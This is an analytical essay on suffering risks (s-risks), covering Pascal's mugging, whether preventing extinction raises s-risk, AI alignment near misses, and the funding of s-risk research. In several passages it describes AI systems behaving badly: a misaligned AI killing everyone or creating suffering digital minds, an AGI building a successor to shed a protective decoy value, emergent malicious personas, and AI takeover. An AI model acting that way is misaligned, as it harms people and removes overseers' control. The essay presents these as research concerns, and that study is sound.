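It also raises doubt about whether designed minds will escape the imbalance between suffering and pleasure found in animals. If future minds compete as animals did, and intense suffering motivates them better than intense pleasure, competition could preserve or increase that imbalance. Shulman's argument fits a future in which someone deliberately creates joy, but it applies much less to one in which minds are built to outcompete others.

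Even if joy and pain could be equally intense, people could disagree about whether they matter equally. Counting them equally implies that it can be right to torture some beings to give others enough pleasure, which the Center for Reducing Suffering regards as the most serious problem for that view. It also argues that nobody suffers from the absence of happiness in an empty world, while the victims of an s-risk would urgently need help. A classical utilitarian can answer that losing a vast happy future is a great loss even if nobody is left to mind. No discovery about brains would settle this disagreement, so two people could agree on everything Shulman predicts and still have values of *k* that differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

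### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Someone in the discussion objected that the first reader's argument would leave people open to Pascal's mugging, the puzzle in which a stranger promises an infinite reward for $100. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* credits Yudkowsky with the original version, in which a mugger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely the threat is, he can name a number of victims large enough to make up for its low probability.

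An argument for preventing s-risks would have the same flaw if it relied on raising *k* to make up for any probability, however tiny. The first reader answered that the charge applies only to someone who thinks one-in-a-million events are as rare as meeting God in person. Lewis (2023), in *Most*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, makes a similar point about AI safety in general. Suspicion is reasonable when someone treats a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>40</sup> lives as equal to saving 10<sup>20</sup> for certain. But most people who work on AI safety think the risk is more like 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, and nobody calls precautions against dangers of that size a mugging.

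Daniel gave another reason in his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Pascal's original wager, that people should believe in God to avoid any chance of hell, relies on one religious text among many, and nothing shows that its hell is more likely than a hell for believers. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) extends this reply to the mugging. If a mugger might reward you for paying, some other mugger might reward you for refusing, and without evidence to favour either, the two tiny chances cancel out. Daniel thinks the evidence about s-risks is not balanced in this way, because known technologies and motives make some futures more likely than others.

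These replies work if the probabilities are as high as their defenders believe. Even 0.1%, the figure in the break-even example, is far higher than the probabilities in a Pascal's mugging. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that s-risks deserve weight in proportion to their probability, but shouldn't override every other moral concern. Someone who puts the probability of s-risks at one in a trillion can reasonably reject the argument, as long as that figure isn't just a way of expressing disbelief.

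A small change in the probability of an s-risk is different from a small probability. If a research project eliminated a ten-thousandth of a 0.1% risk, it would have a one in ten million chance of preventing the outcome. Individual projects to prevent extinction also have only a small chance of mattering, so this isn't an objection to s-risk work in particular. Drivers fasten their seat belts on trips where the chance of a fatal crash is about as low, but they can rely on accident records, while people working on an s-risk project have to guess whether it will help at all.

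The charge is hardest to answer when most of the probability comes from one kind of event and most of the severity from another. Suppose s-risks have a total probability of 0.1%, and nearly all of them are accidents with a *k* of 1. The other one in a thousand involves an agent that produces suffering as efficiently as it can, with a *k* of a million. The average *k* is then about 1,001, and if both kinds of work are equally effective, s-risks matter about ten times as much as a 10% chance of extinction. Almost all of that importance comes from an event with a probability of one in a million. Someone who ignores chances that small would conclude that s-risks matter a hundredth as much as extinction, even if she agrees that their total probability is 0.1%.

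## Does reducing extinction risk raise or lower s-risk?

Preventing extinction can make an s-risk more likely, because several routes to astronomical suffering require a civilisation that survives and spreads into space. It can also make one less likely, for instance if the alternative was an AI that killed everyone and then ran simulations full of suffering. Because the two probabilities don't always rise and fall together, a change in p(doom) may not show how s-risk is changing.

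### The arithmetic

Let E be the event that humanity dies out, and S the event that an s-risk occurs. Humanity either dies out or it doesn't, so

P(S) = P(E) × P(S | E) + (1 − P(E)) × P(S | not E)

The vertical bar means "given". The overall probability of an s-risk is the probability of extinction times the chance of an s-risk if humanity dies out, plus the probability of survival times the chance of an s-risk if humanity survives.

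The table applies the identity to invented figures.

| | Extinction | S-risk, given extinction | S-risk, given survival | S-risk overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 0.5% | 2% | 1.7% |
| Extinction risk halves and nothing else changes | 10% | 0.5% | 2% | 1.85% |
| Extinction risk halves and survival also becomes safer | 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Extinction risk halves, but the rescued futures are unusually dangerous | 10% | 0.5% | 2.33% | 2.15% |

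In the second row, ten percentage points of probability move from futures with a 0.5% chance of an s-risk to futures with a 2% chance, which adds 0.15 percentage points to the total probability of an s-risk. Whether the total rises or falls depends only on which of the two conditional probabilities is larger.

A modest improvement in the futures where humanity survives reverses the result. With extinction risk halved, the total chance of an s-risk falls below 1.7% if the chance given survival drops from 2% to just under 1.83%, a reduction of about a twelfth. Better AI alignment or institutions that protect digital minds might achieve that.

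The last row concerns futures that would otherwise have ended in extinction. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* warns that preventing extinction doesn't automatically reduce s-risks, especially given the kind of world that would be saved. A world that narrowly escapes nuclear war may be more violent and less cooperative than one that was never close to it. If the saved futures have a 5% chance of an s-risk while other surviving futures still have 2%, halving extinction risk raises the total s-risk to 2.15%.

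The answer also depends on how s-risk is defined. Under the loosest version of the historical threshold, a flourishing galaxy counts as an s-risk if a tiny share of its minds suffer. If half of all futures without extinction are like that, halving extinction risk raises s-risk by about five percentage points.

Preventing extinction can be worthwhile even if it raises s-risk. In the second row, the chance of a future that avoids both disasters rises by 9.8 percentage points, while s-risk rises by 0.15. On the previous section's scale, where a good future is worth 1 and an s-risk −*k*, preventing extinction is worthwhile for anyone who sets *k* below about 65.

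### What extinction leaves behind

The chance of an s-risk after extinction depends on what caused the extinction. The next table keeps the 2% chance given survival and uses invented figures for three causes.

| Cause of extinction | Who could still suffer | Chance of an s-risk afterwards | Effect on s-risk of preventing ten points of this risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI kills everyone and spreads into space | Digital minds that it creates | 3% | Falls by 0.1 points |
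| A pandemic kills all humans but spares other animals | Wild animals, and any later civilisation and its victims | 0.2% | Rises by 0.18 points |
| A catastrophe ends all life on Earth | Only beings elsewhere | 0.01% | Rises by 0.2 points |

The sign in the first row is the most disputed. A misaligned AI would probably colonise space and might create many digital minds as tools, without concern for their welfare. But some writers tentatively suspect that it would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. If the figure for misaligned AI were 1% instead of 3%, preventing extinction by AI would raise s-risk as well.

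If a pandemic killed all humans, the planet might remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which could be long enough for another species to develop technology. Wild animals would go on suffering with no one to help them. If humanity survived, it might relieve that suffering, or it might take wildlife to other planets. Even a one-in-a-million chance that people would spread wildlife to a million planets like Earth adds, in expectation, one Earth's worth of wild animals. Whether that outweighs the chance of help depends mostly on how likely people are to intervene in nature, which many environmentalists oppose.

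The end of all life would remove nearly every source of suffering on Earth, along with everything good. Making it less likely therefore raises s-risk by almost the full 2% of the probability shifted to survival.

### Is preventing extinction good on balance?

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) concluded that efforts to prevent human extinction are good in expectation on many moral views that judge actions by their consequences, even though a future with humanity could be worse than one without it. Such efforts could raise s-risk and still be good in expectation, because a larger chance of a very good future can outweigh the added risk. Effective altruists wrote two long replies, one by a critic who gives suffering special weight and the other by a team of five who had agreed beforehand to argue against the article.

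The case for reducing extinction risk assumes that the next billions of years matter morally and that extra happy lives make the world better. Since a civilisation that colonised space could contain vastly more beings than one that stayed on Earth, nearly all the expected good and bad lies in futures with space settlement. Suffering-focused critics accept that the distant future matters but reject simply adding up welfare. They object that this implies a world of blissful people with no suffering can be worse than one with a vast number of people in agony, as long as the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

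**Extrapolating from today.** Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagined present-day humanity spreading through space with its animals. They judged the average human life to be good, the average farmed animal's life probably bad, and the lives of wild animals unclear but potentially bad. There are about 10,000 times as many wild vertebrates as humans, and at least 100 million times as many insects and spiders. Total welfare was positive when they weighted animals by their number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a millionth of a human under the first rule but a thousandth under the second, which lets the many small animals dominate the total. Because the result depended on the weighting, they drew no conclusion from this step.

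Farming may well become kinder or disappear, as they expect. The suffering-focused critic replies that someone in 1921 who trusted moral progress to prevent a large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come. Digital minds, which seem even stranger to people than animals do, could be the next case.

**What future agents will want.** The case for optimism depends mostly on this premise. Future agents might share the values that people today would hold after careful reflection, be indifferent to them, or want the opposite. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the last is very unlikely, because there are countless things to want and few of them are the reverse of what people value. Even a paperclip maximiser has no particular aversion to flourishing life. They also expect deliberate efforts to matter more than side effects, because a mind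 designed for bliss could produce far more welfare from the same resources than a mind designed for work, just as the human body spends only a small part of its energy on its most intense experiences.

The argument applies mainly to agential s-risks. Incidental s-risks can arise from indifference alone, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that some of the most discussed s-risks are side effects. They reply that even a little concern for digital workers could prevent much of the suffering, since most of it could probably be avoided with little loss of productivity. The critic answers that shared values don't guarantee that suffering will be prevented, because civilisations that survive and spread will tend to be those that favour spreading life, and they may accept the suffering that comes with it.

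**Leaving the choice to descendants.** If humanity survives, wiser descendants can still decide not to colonise space, whereas extinction removes the choice. Both sides think this "option value" is fairly small. In an invented example, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that good and indifferent people were equally likely to control the future. They also gave equal odds to two moral views, one focused on preventing harm and the other balanced, and assigned a value to colonising space in each case.

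| Who controls the future | Harm-focused view | Balanced view |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent agents | −100 | −5 |
| Good agents | −10, or 0 if they can decide against it | 100 |

The option turns only the −10 into 0, which raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25. It leaves the −100 unchanged, because indifferent agents would colonise space anyway. The argument is therefore weakest for the futures with the worst s-risks.

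**Someone else might colonise space.** If humanity goes extinct, aliens or a later species from Earth could spread through space instead, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect their values to be further from ours. This should make people who are pessimistic about humanity less opposed to saving it. Suppose human settlement would create 40 units of good and 60 of bad, a net value of −20. Suppose another civilisation would create half as much in total, with three times as much bad as good. That gives 12.5 units of good and 37.5 of bad, a net value of −25. If there is a 20% chance that it would replace humanity, extinction has an expected value of −5, so saving humanity has a value of −20 − (−5) = −15, instead of the −20 it would have if extinction left space empty.

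That is better for humanity's case, but still negative. As the critic points out, the replacement argument changes a pessimist's verdict only if the other civilisation is worse than humanity by a factor of more than one divided by the probability that it replaces us. If that probability is 20%, the other civilisation would have to be more than five times as bad. It would also start much later, so it would reach less of the universe.

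**Rescuing those who already suffer.** A surviving civilisation might discover suffering elsewhere and relieve it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guessed a 20% chance that the universe is already full of beings we would care about, and assumed that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on reducing harm. They also assumed that future agents would spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on aims directly opposed to them. On these figures, expected spending on reducing harm is about 5% of altruistic spending (20% × 25%), while spending on creating harm is one fortieth of it, or 2.5%.

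The critic accepts every figure except the ratio of 40 to 1, and would put it no higher than 10 to 1. At 10 to 1, the harm created rises to 10% and the harm reduced falls to 4.5%, so the conclusion reverses. The two harms are equal at a ratio of about 20 to 1, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish a ratio of 10 from one of 40. The calculation also leaves out new suffering created as a by-product, such as the suffering of digital workers. Including it would make the result worse for humanity.

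**Useful side effects.** Most things that could kill everyone are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions and leave survivors. Preventing pandemics and nuclear wars therefore also prevents catastrophes that could leave a poorer, more hostile world to develop powerful AI. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimated that this benefit adds half as much long-term value as preventing extinction itself. Such work also tends to promote international cooperation. In *Discussion Thread* (2025), part of a debate among effective altruists about whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures in which humanity survives, Peter Wildeford doubted that the two were so distinct. He reasoned that literal extinction is hard to bring about and that much policy work on global catastrophes covers many lesser threats.

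The critic agrees that cooperation is valuable but thinks anyone who wants more of it should promote it directly. A catastrophe might also delay the technology that s-risks require, but the critic still tends to favour preventing the catastrophes that would damage cooperation most.

Side effects seem to matter a great deal to how people judge efforts to prevent extinction. One of the five opponents gave a 30% chance that a button which lowered extinction risk and changed nothing else would do good in expectation, but a 75% chance that real efforts to prevent extinction do. The other four gave at least a 50% chance that preventing extinction is good, even though they had agreed to argue the opposite.

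People who focus on suffering are more divided. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote Brian Tomasik, who no longer supported efforts to reduce existential risks other than those from AGI, partly because some of those other risks could cause complete extinction and not just a destructive conflict. They also quote the philosopher David Pearce, who argued that only humans or their successors could ever end the cruelty of the rest of nature. Lukas Gloor found most work against extinction unpromising from a suffering-focused point of view, except AI alignment.

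### Does AI safety work lower s-risk?

The case for that exception is that a misaligned AI might fill the universe with suffering digital minds instead of leaving it empty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think preventing this is probably good even on the view most sceptical about saving humanity. An aligned AI could also help stop cruel uses of technology.

But alignment work can also create new s-risks. If an AI cares about people, its rivals could threaten to hurt people to coerce it, whereas they could only threaten the paperclips of an AI that cares about nothing else. Partly successful alignment could also produce a near miss, an AI whose goals are close to human values but differ in a way that causes great suffering. And a cruel owner may be able to use a reliably obedient AI to make others suffer.

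Suppose safety work changes the outcome in 10% of possible futures, each of which would otherwise have a misaligned AI and a 3% chance of an s-risk. Without the work, these futures contribute 0.3 percentage points to the total probability of an s-risk. If they all become successes with a 1% chance of an s-risk, they contribute 0.1 points. But if one in twenty becomes a near miss with a 50% chance, they contribute 9.5% × 1% + 0.5% × 50%, or about 0.35 points, so s-risk rises. Under these assumptions, the work lowers s-risk only if near misses make up less than about 4% of the affected futures.

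Nobody knows the real share, and it probably differs between kinds of safety work. Methods for testing an AI or shutting it down can prevent extinction without teaching it what people most fear. Research on how AI systems can avoid destructive conflicts could reduce both extinction risk and s-risk. Teaching an AI all of human values, by contrast, could harm people if the result is a near miss, which is why some proposals advise against trying it early.

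### Keeping AI designs away from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky uses the term "hyperexistential separation" for designing an AGI so that many things would have to change before it produced a fate worse than death. An AGI with an exact description of human values lacks this separation, because a single reversed sign would turn it into Tomasik's SignFlip. A blackmailer could also use that description to find the threat that would work best against the AGI.

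One apparent remedy is to give the AGI a decoy. Its designers could add a second set of values, *W*, under which the worst possible event is that somebody writes a particular meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper. If the sign flipped, the AGI would fill the universe with such papers, which would be no worse than paperclips. A blackmailer would also threaten to produce the papers instead of torturing anyone. (Surrogate goals, which earlier sections mentioned as a defence against threats, rely on the same idea.)

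Yudkowsky argues that this version would fail because a capable AGI would notice that nobody would write the string if the AGI did not care about it. Its easiest way to prevent the string from being written would be to build a successor without *W*, which would also remove the protection. A possible fix is to choose an event that would happen occasionally anyway, so that deleting *W* would not prevent it. The designers would then have to give *W* enough weight to attract threats, but not so much that the AGI spent all its effort preventing a trivial event.

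He prefers to keep the dangerous information out of an early AGI. Such a system would carry out limited tasks and avoid every large effect on the world that its operators had not approved. It would therefore avoid terrible outcomes without needing a description of what makes them terrible. If people train it with labelled examples, he thinks they should give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing its goals would then not make it aim for torture in particular, because nothing in the system would distinguish torture from death.

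Yudkowsky thinks it is worth keeping AI away from fates worse than death even if their probability is already tiny. Few wrong goals would lead to such fates, since an AI with the wrong goals would usually only kill people. Engineers can't keep AI away from ordinary extinction in the same way, because any AI powerful enough to save the world could probably destroy it if somebody removed its limits. They have to rely on preventing errors instead.

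The advice is harder to follow with systems trained on huge amounts of human writing, because that writing describes in detail what people dread. A model may learn the difference between torture and death even if nobody labels it. Separation could still guide what developers train the system to aim for, even if they can't control everything it learns. It would do little to stop an owner who wants to cause suffering and can tell an obedient AI what to do.

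### Who bears the risk, and for whose benefit?

An action that raises s-risk can still have positive expected value if its other benefits are big enough. In his 2025 paper, Knutsson argues that positive expected value isn't enough to justify such an action. He draws on the ethics of risk, a branch of philosophy about when people may expose others to danger.

Besides consent, the kind of benefit matters. Knutsson imagines a driver who takes a badly injured person to hospital a little faster than usual, at a slightly higher risk to pedestrians. That seems right if it saves the passenger from chronic pain, but it would seem wrong to drive the same way just to make a passenger's pleasure more intense. He calls the second kind of gain a pure benefit, one that doesn't reduce anything bad, and thinks creating happy people in the distant future may be another example.

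He distinguishes two effects of extinction. The first is the suffering and death of people who already exist, which he treats as a great many personal disasters. The second is that happy future people will never live, which he doesn't consider a disaster, just as it isn't a disaster when a lifeless planet stays lifeless. Most writers on existential risk would disagree, since they see the missing future as the main reason extinction is worse than other catastrophes.

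Even someone who values that future has to answer his point about who takes the gamble. The people who would suffer in a terrible future are probably not the ones who would have flourished in a good one, because such different histories would produce different individuals. The victims would therefore have had no chance to gain from the gamble, which others would have taken on their behalf to benefit people who never came to exist.

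Knutsson concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least not increase it. In the first table, halving extinction risk would fail this test if nothing else changed, but would pass if survival also became safer. A ban on every measure that raises s-risk even slightly might rule out a vaccine that saves billions of living people, but Knutsson's "generally" allows exceptions for such cases. People at risk from a pandemic haven't consented to that danger either, and protecting them is not a pure benefit.

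In practice he sees a large overlap between the two aims. Preventing the worst global conflicts and improving political institutions would protect those alive today and could also reduce s-risks.

### Cooperation between people with different values

None of these critics recommends trying to make extinction more likely. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* explicitly rejects that idea and supports devoting some effort to making the future better if humanity survives. The suffering-focused critic adds that disruptive or violent attempts to raise extinction risk would discredit concern for suffering and betray people with other values, and could cause terrible catastrophes without ending humanity. Uncertainty about one's own moral views is a further reason to avoid such drastic and irreversible acts.

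Cooperation also affects how people should try to prevent s-risks. If a mostly happy civilisation mistreats its digital workers, nearly everyone can support a law that protects them. Only someone with a very strong focus on suffering could welcome preventing the whole civilisation from existing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a similar point about people who want to conserve ecosystems and people who want to help wild animals. The two groups' aims often clash in practice but are not opposites, so there is room for compromise.

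To see what a bargain might look like using the figures from the beginning of this section, suppose one group could spend its whole budget on cutting extinction risk from 20% to 10%, which would raise s-risk from 1.7% to 1.85%. It agrees to spend part of the budget on protections for digital minds instead, so extinction risk falls only to 11%, but the chance of an s-risk given survival falls from 2% to 1.8%. Overall s-risk is then about 1.66%, slightly below the original 1.7%. The group gives up one percentage point of its planned reduction in extinction risk, and people who care most about suffering no longer have a reason to oppose the remaining nine.

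## Are s-risks neglected relative to extinction risk?

Anyone who wants to make such a bargain has to know how people and money are divided now. "S-risks are neglected" can mean that few people work on them, that fewer do so than their importance warrants, or that one more person would do more good working on them than on extinction risk. None of these claims follows from the others. For example, a problem may have very few people working on it and still be too small to need more. Even if it does need more, there may be no job that a particular volunteer could do well.

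### People and money

In September 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on reducing s-risks. In June 2026, its career guide *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* put the number working on AI alignment and control at about 1,000, at least 20 times the 2022 estimate for s-risks. According to the guide, many other risks also have only tens of people working on them, so s-risks are not unusual in having so few.

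The true ratio could be higher or lower. The two counts are almost four years apart, and some of the 50 study AI systems, so they are probably also among the 1,000. Other people work to prevent extinction by pandemic or nuclear war, which makes the imbalance larger. But some alignment research may reduce s-risks even if the researchers never use the term. If one in twenty of the 1,000 did such research, the number of people reducing s-risks would roughly double.

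Two organisations do most of the explicit work. The larger is the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems and also makes grants. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the Center gives these totals:

| Period | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million |
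| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million |

The first period lasts almost 18 months (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Trustees' report*, 2022), so annual spending rose faster than it appears to in the table. Income fell by about a quarter between 2023 and 2024.

The Center on Long-Term Risk then lost several of its leaders. Its executive director stepped down in January 2025 and its new research director left in August, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). The remaining staff cut back on recruiting and supporting new researchers. For 2026 they hoped to raise $400,000, partly to hire three to five people. The Center's *Transparency* page lists its institutional donors as Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland.

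The Center for Reducing Suffering is much smaller. It grew from three people to seven in 2025, but many are part-time, and the team is equivalent to about five full-time staff. Its annual budget used to be about $125,000, and it expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026 (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). Explaining how seven people could live on that, co-founder Tobias Baumann said that he doesn't need a regular salary and that the others earn moderate ones. All the money comes from individual donors, according to the center's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

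Together the two organisations spend roughly $3 million a year. For comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists give about $400 million a year to end factory farming. The s-risk total is less than 1% of that.

80,000 Hours now lists s-risks among its "emerging priorities", along with the moral status of digital minds and space governance. Its "core problems" include loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics and factory farming. It labels its s-risk profile "sometimes recommended". It puts extinction first because it guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely, and because it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on them. But it admits that so few people have studied s-risks that it's hard to know how likely they are.

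### How many people would be enough?

Suppose each doubling of the number of people working on a problem solves the same share of it. The value of adding one more person is then proportional to the problem's importance divided by the number of people already working on it, so a community does the most good by dividing its members in proportion to the problems' importance. With 50 people working on s-risks and 1,000 on extinction from AI, the division is right if s-risks are a twentieth as important, and too few people work on s-risks if they are more important than that.

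How much they matter depends on their probability and on *k*, which says how far an s-risk falls below extinction if a good future is one unit above it. With a 10% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of an s-risk, these are the best divisions of the same 1,050 people:

| *k* | People on s-risks | People on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,040 |
| 5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 525 | 525 |
| 1,000 | 955 | 95 |

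Someone with a *k* of 1 should think that about five times as many people work on s-risks as should, even though only 50 do. If work on s-risks is also ten times less effective, *k* has to be 50 to justify the current number. A low head count therefore isn't enough to show that s-risks get too little attention. People who agree about the head count will still disagree about whether it is too low, because they disagree about how likely and how severe s-risks are.

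The model also assumes that every person is equally useful from the start, which overstates the value of adding people to a young field. Researchers on s-risks are still trying to find out which measures would help. 80,000 Hours advises people to understand the area well before attempting concrete work, and most current work consists of research or encouraging others to join. If there are few projects to staff, a twentyfold increase in people would mostly produce more people looking for projects. That search is still necessary, though, and alignment research also began without an agreed list of useful projects.

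AI safety is short of people too. Many attendees wrote memos before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, and the organisers found broad agreement in them that the field lacks talent more than money. If so, a researcher who moves from preventing an AI takeover to preventing s-risks leaves a gap that would be hard to fill.

### Why so few people choose s-risks

In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a post on LessWrong and the EA Forum, Dawn Drescher considers s-risks from AI more important, more neglected and easier to reduce than misalignment, and guesses that about a tenth as many people work on them. Drescher lists possible explanations for the complacency and invites readers to vote on them. In a footnote, Drescher puts the chance of an s-risk from AI at between 0.1% and 10%, one of the very few percentages published for this risk.

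Only some of these explanations support the view that s-risks get too little attention. If people avoid the subject for reasons that would apply however important it was, the low numbers are not evidence of how important it is. But the numbers may be about right if people avoid the subject because they have considered s-risks and found them very improbable.

Sadness is a reason of the first kind. Thinking about extreme suffering is draining, and Drescher had heard that wealthy technology founders, who pay for much of the research, would rather fund exciting projects than hear about misery. One reader of the post wrote that past trauma related to pain made it hard to think about s-risks at all, and suspected that a few alignment researchers avoid them for similar reasons. Drescher answered that the daily work is mostly writing papers and game theory simulations, which makes it easy to forget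 about the suffering itself.

Self-interest could have a similar effect. Extinction would kill the people now deciding what to work on, while the victims of the worst s-risks would probably be digital minds or other beings who don't exist yet. Drescher also thought that many people either hadn't heard of s-risks or were working on whatever their friends worked on.

Others may avoid the subject because they associate it with negative utilitarianism. Drescher replied that people can care about involuntary suffering along with happiness, family and tradition, and that nearly everyone does. A related worry is that public discussion of s-risks might encourage someone to conclude that the world would be better off destroyed. Drescher thought this fear was greatly exaggerated. A utilitarian who wanted to maximize happiness might also, in theory, want to replace humanity with happier beings, and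 nobody avoids discussing happiness for that reason.

The explanation that would justify the low numbers is that s-risks are too unlikely. In the discussion under Drescher's post, one reader thought this was the most common view. On this view, astronomically good and astronomically bad futures are each a tiny fraction of those an AI might bring about, but powerful agents are trying to bring about the good ones. Another reader saw no realistic way for an AI to want suffering, but expected human sadists to torture digital copies of people for fun, and ranked s-risks second among all problems. Both had evidently thought about the question, so their judgements are better evidence than a lack of interest would be. But neither had made a careful estimate, as the second reader acknowledged.

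Drescher also described a psychological form of the objection. People may find it hard to devote their careers to preventing an outcome that isn't the most likely one, even if they accept that its severity makes up for its lower probability. Drescher had no reply to this. This difficulty would explain why someone with a *k* of 100 might still choose to work on extinction.

Researchers who work on s-risks may be biased in the other direction. Lukas Gloor wrote in 2023 that he and other early researchers had started with a kind of event that would be terrible by their own values and then looked for ways it might happen, rather than starting with a visible problem and asking how to fix it. He pointed out that people who search for reasons to expect a disaster are likely to find some, and that the scenario that looks worst after a long search has probably been overestimated. A panel that combined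 these researchers with people who find the topic too upsetting to consider would contain both kinds of error, and they might not cancel out.

### Would one more person do more good there?

Gloor's main point in 2023 was that the wrong people might be working on s-risks. The people who started this work felt strongly about suffering, but that gave them no special skill at preventing it. Useful measures would often involve the design and training of very powerful AI systems, which alignment researchers understand better. He therefore asked alignment researchers, especially those who like to think about how the whole transition to advanced AI might go, to give some attention to s-risks.

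Gloor also had to explain how anyone could affect events so far ahead, since preventing an s-risk seems to require forecasts well beyond what forecasters have shown they can make. His answer is that agents keep pursuing their goals as circumstances change, so someone who shapes what the first powerful AI systems value, or how they make decisions, can influence a distant future without predicting it in detail. For example, researchers could try to prevent spiteful or sadistic tendencies in such systems. Even people who expect alignment to fail could work on this, since some misaligned systems would be much worse than others.

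This gives alignment researchers an advantage at s-risk work, but that doesn't mean they should do it. Suppose an alignment researcher can produce 10 units of progress a year on alignment or 6 on s-risks, while a philosopher who cares deeply about suffering can produce 1 on alignment or 2 on s-risks. The researcher is three times as productive at s-risk work, but she gives up 1.67 units of alignment progress for each unit she makes on s-risks, while the philosopher gives up only half a unit. Unless a unit of progress on s-risks is worth at least 1.67 units on alignment, she should keep working on alignment and leave s-risks to the philosopher.

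Gloor recognised that the answer depends on what else a researcher could be doing. Much of his appeal was only for alignment researchers to watch for promising measures and to get in touch if they already had ideas. That could be worthwhile even for the researcher in the example, because her first few hours might be worth far more than her average hour if she notices an opportunity that people without her training would miss. He also acknowledged that 2023 might be too early to know what the relevant AI systems would look like.

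The Center on Long-Term Risk has since moved in the direction he suggested. Some of its staff now study "personas", the characters that language models take on. They contributed to the first paper on emergent misalignment, which found that a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can become malicious in general. They also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple way to limit this effect. The center says that OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up on the research, and it considers malicious personas an especially worrying failure for s-risks. This supports Gloor's claim that the skills overlap. It also means that someone who wants to reduce s-risks might work on an ordinary alignment team, where nobody would count them among the 50.

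Drescher thought new s-risk researchers should ideally come from outside alignment, which is also badly short of people. Drescher also argued that their task would be easier than that of alignment researchers. Aligning an AI means hitting a tiny target among all possible goals, while avoiding an s-risk is more like not shooting the person next to you at a shooting range. If most s-risks come from conflict, researchers could invent the equivalent of escrow, where a third party holds both sides' goods until each has delivered. Every sensible AI would have reason to use it, because fighting wastes resources.

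A reader objected that if every sensible AI would want such a method, AI systems could invent it themselves, so human work would help only if some systems would otherwise fail to invent it. Another reader, who considered conflict between AI systems a top priority, agreed with the objection to Drescher's argument but thought there were good reasons to expect some rational systems to fight anyway.

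The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on this problem through "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that leave no party worse off than ordinary bargaining would. Its researchers are trying to determine when AI systems would fail to adopt these methods unprompted, and want to propose policies to AI companies. They also study how efforts to promote the methods could undermine those methods. If a well-meant project can make things worse, an extra person might do harm, particularly one who joins in a hurry. In the discussion of Drescher's post, one reader warned that even publishing game theory simulations could be dangerous.

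Leaving probability aside, Drescher estimates that s-risk work is 10<sup>12</sup> times as valuable as other work on existential risk. Neglect contributes a factor of ten, because a tenth as many people work on s-risks. A much larger factor, about 300 million, comes from Drescher's view that a second of extreme suffering is worth accepting only in return for about ten years of extreme bliss. If the three factors multiply, tractability has to supply the remaining factor of about 300. Someone who used an exchange rate of 1 and accepted the rest would get 3,000 instead of 10<sup>12</sup>. If they also thought s-risks were a hundred times harder to reduce than alignment, instead of 300 times easier, they would get 0.1.

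Most volunteers first face practical obstacles. One of Drescher's readers asked whether a nurse who reads a book about AI should go back to university for a second degree, and noted that the organisations reject most qualified applicants. Drescher had tried a few options, struggled to stay focused on research because feedback came too slowly, and settled on improving how such work gets funded. In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk received a record number of applications for its summer fellowship and took four people, keeping the group small so that each would have good supervision. An experienced supervisor might have helped more that year than extra applicants, who would not have made much difference.

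### The move away from extinction

The comparison with extinction may be getting out of date, because many people who used to focus on extinction have turned to other dangers. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) writes that a decade ago longtermists, who consider the far future a key moral priority, mostly wanted to prevent events that would kill everyone. Now they often worry more about a small group of people using AI to seize permanent power.

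She suggests several causes. AI systems turned out to understand human intentions fairly well, so an AI with completely alien goals seems less likely. Progress has also been fast but not sudden, so ambitious people have time to see that controlling advanced AI would be useful, while governments may not have time to stop them. The US government has also become less respectful of limits on its own power than she expected. She is unsure how far these reasons justify the change. Some people may be following fashion, or choosing a cause that the public finds easier to believe in. Extinction is also one of the few events whose effects are certain to last, whereas most attempts to influence the distant future fade.

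Attendees of the 2026 Summit showed similar preferences. The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various areas, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Human takeover with the help of AI scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources to go to preventing it. Efforts to make the future better if humanity survives scored +0.51. Takeover by a misaligned AI scored −0.14, mainly because respondents who expect AGI after 2032 wanted fewer resources to go to preventing it.

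These scores are hard to interpret. One critic pointed out that the recommended reading for the event included memos by prominent people arguing for more work on human takeover, although the organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Respondents could also have assumed either a fixed budget, where marking one thing up meant marking another down, or a growing one, where they could ask for more of everything.

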